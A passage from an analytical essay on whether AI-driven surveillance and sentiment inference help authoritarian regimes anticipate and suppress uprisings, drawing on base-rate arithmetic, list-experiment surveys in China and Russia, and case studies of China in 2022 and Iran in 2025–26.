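The correction can also go out of date. Suppose the regime corrects for a sensitivity of 50%, but people then become less careful and sensitivity returns to 80%. The classifier flags 44% again, but the formula now puts discontent at 80%. The ruler would think discontent had doubled when people had only become more open. He would face the choice that Gehlbach and colleagues describe, between mobilising his forces against a threat that may not exist and holding back when the danger may be real.

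### Finding the people to arrest

The formula can correct totals but not errors about individuals. In the first row of the table, 12 of every 44 people flagged are contented, and the police have no way to tell which 12. The share of people wrongly flagged rises sharply when the police are looking for something rarer than discontent, such as the ability to organise a protest.

The trade-off between false positives and missed opponents, which Anastasopoulos and Lian call the calibration dilemma, arises mainly because genuine threats are rare. In their example, a system is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 is a genuine threat. A city of a million would have 100 such people, and the system would catch 99 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900, or about 10,000 harmless people, so about 99 in every 100 people flagged would be innocent.

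They conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is too strong.

Before arresting anyone, the police can run a second check on the 10,000 or so people the software flags, using different evidence. If this check is also 99% accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, it leaves 98 real threats and about 100 innocent people. A third such check would leave 97 real threats and about one innocent person. In practice the errors will often be related. A journalist who reads about protests for her work may look suspicious in her search history, messages and contacts, so each extra check would remove fewer mistakes than in this calculation.

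Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can sort leads for human reviewers, but they expect the reviewers to become a bottleneck. In a country of 1.4 billion, the first stage would flag about 14 million people. Language models could probably do much of the reading, which would relieve the bottleneck but wouldn't make the evidence more independent.

How much a false positive hurts the regime also depends on what the police do with it. Jailing a harmless person for a month gives her and her family a grievance, but if the police only read her messages for that month, she may never find out. A brutal regime might accept even the wrongful arrests, although each one takes police time and, as the earlier ten-person example showed, detaining the wrong person can start a bandwagon.

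Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that people learn from false positives that compliance doesn't guarantee safety. That is true, but in their example a harmless person has a 1% chance of being on the list and an organiser has a 99% chance, so staying out of politics would still greatly reduce the risk. The system would waste most of the police's time but still deter people effectively, at least if they understood these odds.

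When discontent is widespread, most of the people an accurate system flags are actually discontented. If 40% of people oppose the government, a system that is 99% accurate flags about 40% of the population, and more than 98 in 100 of those flagged are discontented. But the regime couldn't arrest that many people.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further, stronger reasons for doubting that better AI will solve the problem. First, people change their behaviour once they learn what the software looks for, for instance by leaving their phones at home. Second, local officials and the companies that sell the software have reasons to exaggerate how well it works. Both make the true error rate higher than the advertised one. The difference will vary between countries and over time, and no formula can predict it.

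### Predicting when people will act

Even if a regime solved all these problems and knew everyone's private preferences exactly, it still wouldn't know their thresholds. Two people who hate the government equally could have thresholds of 10% and 70%, and in the ten-person society a small error about one person's threshold was enough to make the prediction wrong.

A regime could use software to try to estimate people's thresholds from past protests. Phone locations would show roughly how large the crowd was when each person joined. But a regime that prevents most protests has few examples to learn from, which is a version of Yang's problem. Someone who joined a march about bus fares when it reached 500 people might need a much larger crowd before calling for the president to resign. Her threshold will also change if the police respond to a forecast by arresting her friends.

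Triggering events are probably even harder to predict. A system that treated every self-immolation in Tunisia as the start of a revolution would have given dozens of false alarms before Bouazizi's, and one that learned from those cases to expect nothing would have missed his. Better knowledge of private opinion would not have distinguished his case from the others, so the main reason Kuran forecast further surprises in 1995 would still hold.

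A ruler might manage without knowing the date of an uprising. If he knew which cities were angriest, he could station more police there, and live monitoring could alert him within minutes when a crowd began to form. But he would then be relying on his software in the first hours of a crisis, when people write things they had never dared to write before. Yang found that the accuracy of censorship AI fell most in those conditions.

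## What has happened where regimes use these tools?

Kuran's theory depends on a gap between what people say about a government and what they think of it. Researchers have used list experiments to try to measure that gap in China and Russia.

### How much opposition is hidden?

A market research firm ran two online surveys in China in June and November 2020, each of about 2,000 people, with quotas for age, gender, income and province. Asked directly in June, 94% said they supported Xi Jinping and 86% said that China's current system of government was best. When people were asked only how many statements on a list they agreed with, and not which ones, estimated support was between 65% and 70% for Xi and just above 50% for the system. Among people who said they would not protest, 8% gave fear of the consequences as their reason, but the list method suggested that fear keeps nearly 40% of people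 from protesting.

Other surveys in China have found smaller gaps, of 5 to 14 percentage points for trust in government. Another found no gap, perhaps because some of its harmless statements, such as attending a sports match every week, were easy to check. People interviewed face to face also sometimes count the items on their fingers, which reveals their answers to the interviewer.

*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) concluded that Vladimir Putin's popularity in Russia was mostly real. In January 2015, Russians who saw a list of three politicians said they supported 1.11 of them on average, and those whose list also included Putin said they supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81% supported Putin, compared with 86% who said so when interviewers asked directly.

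The same team repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022, with about 1,600 people each time, and the gap had grown to as much as 29 points. To help test whether this reflected a large rise in preference falsification, *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) also included questions about Fidel Castro, whom Russians have little reason to fear criticising.

| Survey and type of list | Putin: direct | Putin: list | Castro: direct | Castro: list |
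|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and March 2015, politicians | 86–88% | 79–81% | 60% | 51% |
| March 2021, politicians | 63% | 40–44% | 56% | 34% |
| June 2022, politicians | 84% | 63% | 54% | 40% |
| June 2022, everyday statements | 84% | 55% | 54% | 23% |

Support for Castro fell about as much as support for Putin. People seem to undercount items on longer lists, whatever the items are. The researchers therefore think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls indicated, though they can't rule out some falsification.

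This weakens the Chinese result. Those lists also used everyday statements, the format that produced a 31-point gap for Castro, and the average gap in China was slightly smaller. However, the Chinese surveys were online and the Russian ones face to face, and a different online survey in Russia found an error in the opposite direction. The Chinese respondents may also have worried about surveillance even when answering through a list, in which case the true gap would be larger. Many Chinese people probably hide their opposition, but the 40% figure is much less certain than its margin of error implies.

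Some support also depends on whether people think others support the leader. When Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues gave Russians information suggesting that Putin was less popular, support for him fell in a list experiment as well as in direct answers. Some people had apparently changed their minds about him, whereas Kuran's model holds private preferences fixed as expectations about others change.

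### Facial recognition and local protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether surveillance reduces unrest in China. They combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with records of government contracts for facial recognition. The later censorship study by Cao, Li and Yue has the same title.

Police bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after local unrest, so the places with the most of it tend to be those that had the most trouble. A simple comparison between places would therefore mislead. To get around this, the economists used the weather, because rain or thunder can affect whether people protest on a given day and the police can't influence it. They estimated how much unrest the weather would cause in each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city. They then checked whether the same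 conditions produced less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the police's stock of facial recognition technology reduced the effect of the weather on protests by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half when police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This last result makes it less likely that the findings simply reflect well-run local governments buying more technology and having fewer protests.

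The estimate isn't very precise. In two of the four versions of the main test, it is significant only at the 10% level. Only about a quarter of the recorded events are protests, and the rest are demands and threats.

We can learn even less from this design about a national revolt, because it compares prefectures within the same quarter and so filters out anything that raises unrest across the whole country at once. The economists also left out the few events recorded at the national level. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

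### Arrests and public services

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) examines how local governments act when they have better information. A ruler who can't tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied citizens has to win over everyone, for instance by spending on welfare. If he can tell them apart, he can arrest the committed opponents and spend less on everyone else.

China introduced its police surveillance system, the Golden Shield Project, at different times in different places, so Xu could compare counties before and after they received it. The first phase, finished in some areas by 2005, consisted mainly of population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. Counties that had it increased public security spending by 4% to 12% more than the others did. A later phase brought street cameras to 660 pilot counties and districts. These had about 0.1 more political prisoners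 a year; the average for all counties was 0.13.

Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the first phase, and the number of hospital beds grew about 2% less in counties with the cameras. Better information did not lead these governments to make the early concessions a cleverer ruler might have made.

Cotton production was 12% lower in the pilot counties than it would otherwise have been, and it is hard to see why street cameras would cause that. Xu takes this as a sign that local governments were neglecting agriculture. But the pilot counties may also have been urbanising faster, which could explain some of the other differences too.

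Xu did not measure protests, and most of the study period came before modern AI. The difference in prisoners had disappeared by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most of the dissidents or because people had learned to hide.

In the abstract of a 2022 talk at Rutgers, Xu reported evidence that digital surveillance makes people less willing to take part in politics. The evidence came separately from an experiment, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance makes people more obedient at first, but the effect fades as they get used to it. The economists could not show whether the effect lasts, because their records of facial recognition contracts end in 2019 and their records of unrest end in 2020.

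### Software that monitors opinion

Facial recognition identifies people who have already turned up. There is less evidence about how governments use sentiment inference.

In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently based in China, that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a social media monitoring tool. According to this material, the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. OpenAI could not confirm this. In October 2025, it described users with apparent links to the Chinese government who had asked for help planning similar systems. One would scan foreign platforms for political, ethnic and religious content, and another would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of Uyghurs' movements. The users wanted proposals and promotional text, so their requests don't show that anyone built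 the systems.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in December 2025 that China was developing AI to analyse public opinion expressed in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and had begun testing some of it. The leaked dataset that TechCrunch described earlier that year is good evidence that someone was preparing a language model to find political content. Neither the report nor the dataset shows how accurate the systems are.

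The use of surveillance to identify protesters is much better documented. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and found that facial recognition had helped the police detain hundreds of protesters, who had already made their views public.

### China in 2022

During the pandemic, every resident of China had a health code on their phone, and a red code barred them from trains and most public buildings. In the spring of 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. When depositors planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, in June, officials turned the codes of 1,317 of them red.

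The officials knew who the depositors were and could stop many of them from travelling. But the tactic caused outrage across the country, and the city punished five officials for it. Identifying the depositors delayed their protest by a few weeks, but on 10 July hundreds of them gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou. Men in plain clothes beat them and dragged them away, and the next day regulators promised to start repaying the smaller accounts.

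On 13 October, three days before a Communist Party congress, a man hung banners from Sitong Bridge in Beijing to demand an end to lockdowns and Xi's removal. Police took him away within minutes, and censors restricted searches for words as ordinary as "bridge". Nobody joined him, and the congress gave Xi a third term without visible opposition.

Six weeks later, on 24 November, a fire in a locked-down area of Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese blamed the Covid barriers for trapping them, which officials denied. Protests began in Urumqi the next day and spread over the weekend to Shanghai, Beijing and other large cities, and to dozens of universities. Some people in Shanghai called for Xi to step down, and some in Beijing repeated the slogans from the bridge. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which everyone understood but which had no words for censorship software to detect.

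The speed of the protests fits Kuran's theory well, and so does the return of the lone protester's slogans once people were protesting together. But anger about lockdowns was already public, since residents had complained online for months. Most protesters wanted to end the Covid policy, not the regime. The episode therefore shows that a bandwagon can still start under heavy surveillance, but not that it can bring down a government.

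Surveillance was more useful to the police after the protests. The New York Times reported in December that police were using phone data and facial recognition to trace people who had been nearby. They questioned many of these people and detained some, including Cao Zhixin, a young book editor who had recorded a video in case she disappeared. She was in custody until April 2023. In January 2025 a court sentenced the filmmaker Chen Pinlin to three and a half years in prison over a documentary about the protests.

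Meanwhile, the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions on 7 December 2022. The protests probably hastened the change, but some easing had begun on 11 November and infections were already at record levels. The protests did not resume on a similar scale. The arrests may have deterred people, or people may have stayed at home because the government had given them what most of them wanted. The arrests and the policy change happened too close together to separate their effects.

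### Iran from 2022 to 2026

Iran tried to use cameras against a visible form of dissent, women's refusal to cover their hair. UN News' *Iran protests* (2025) reports that Mahsa Amini, 22, died in custody in September 2022 after the morality police arrested her over her hijab. Security forces crushed the mass protests that followed, and UN investigators later put the number of deaths at 551. In April 2023, the police announced that they would use cameras to identify women with uncovered hair and warn them by text message. The government also introduced an app called Nazer that let police and approved volunteers report cars carrying unveiled women. Owners could lose their cars after repeated reports.

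Many women in Tehran went on appearing in public without a headscarf. In December 2024 the government shelved a law that would have imposed harsher penalties. Identifying women was apparently not enough to deter them when the usual punishment was a warning or a fine and so many were willing to risk it. Women who went uncovered also showed others that they would not be alone, and surveillance could not undo that.

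A new wave of protests began in Iran on 28 December 2025. JURIST's *UN resolution calls for investigation into Iran protest-related human rights violations* (2026) attributes it to worsening economic conditions and says the protesters came from various ethnic and religious groups. On 8 January the authorities shut down the internet and telecommunications. Security forces then killed thousands of protesters in two days, as Andres Ilves recounts in Alhurra's *Six Months Later* (2026).

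On 23 January Sara Hossain, who chairs the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, confirmed that there were credible reports of thousands of deaths. She said the authorities had reportedly arrested more than 24,000 people, according to Iran International's *UN fact-finding mission urges Iran accountability for deadly crackdown* (2026). The mission called the crackdown the deadliest on protesters since the 1979 revolution. Radio Farda, reporting the mission's findings in Persian, says the killings took place in all 31 provinces. There is no agreed death toll, partly because the communications blackout hid what was happening. In September the mission concluded that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026).

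Hidden opinion explains less about this revolt than it did about the one in 1978. Iranians had risen up in large numbers only three years earlier, so another revolt was no great surprise, although its timing and size may have been. Mai Sato, the UN Special Rapporteur on Iran, received reports of abuses from activists and from people with no history of activism. The people who sent these reports may not have protested themselves, but the range of sources suggests that the unrest had spread well beyond those a watchlist would normally cover.

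Surveillance did not prevent the uprising, and it is unclear how much it helped the government end it. HRANA (2026), an Iranian human rights news agency, reports that Sato identified lethal force, communications blackouts and charges carrying the death penalty as key elements of the crisis. A regime can use all of these without AI. The blackouts would also have cut off much of the online data that software needs to gauge public opinion, so the government apparently cared more about stopping people from communicating than about monitoring what they said.

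The killings support Slee's objection, against Kuran's model, that larger crowds are not always safer. Surveillance may not work without people to enforce it, but in January 2026 enough of Iran's security forces obeyed. Nobody knows whether they would have kept obeying for another month.

A war followed, which makes the regime's survival harder to explain. The United States and Israel began a new wave of airstrikes on 28 February. In the first two months of the war, Iran executed nine people over the January protests, according to UN figures in Fox News (2026). By July the country had held a funeral for its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Ilves wrote that the official story of foreign-backed terrorists had become impossible to challenge inside Iran. Dozens of prisoners were facing execution over the protests. Fear, the war or both could explain the lack of a second uprising.

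### Why quiet cities can still revolt together

The protests of November 2022 seem to conflict with the statistics on facial recognition. Shanghai and Beijing were presumably among the best-equipped cities in China, yet they had some of the largest protests.

One likely explanation is that the two kinds of unrest spread differently. People who lose their land to a developer have to find each other and persuade others to help, and the police can interrupt this by identifying a few organisers. Lockdowns affected whole cities at once, so the grievance was common knowledge without an organiser having to spread it. Iran's economic decline probably worked in a similar way. Identifying organisers does not have much effect on a grievance that the whole country already shares.

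Preventing local protests may even make a national one more likely. Xu's results suggest that local governments with better surveillance do less to keep people content. Local protests can also show the central government which officials are governing badly, so the central government has less warning when surveillance prevents these protests.

Dictatorships that rely more on digital repression tend to last longer. Researchers have not established that the technology is the reason, since regimes that are already strong may be better able to buy and run it.
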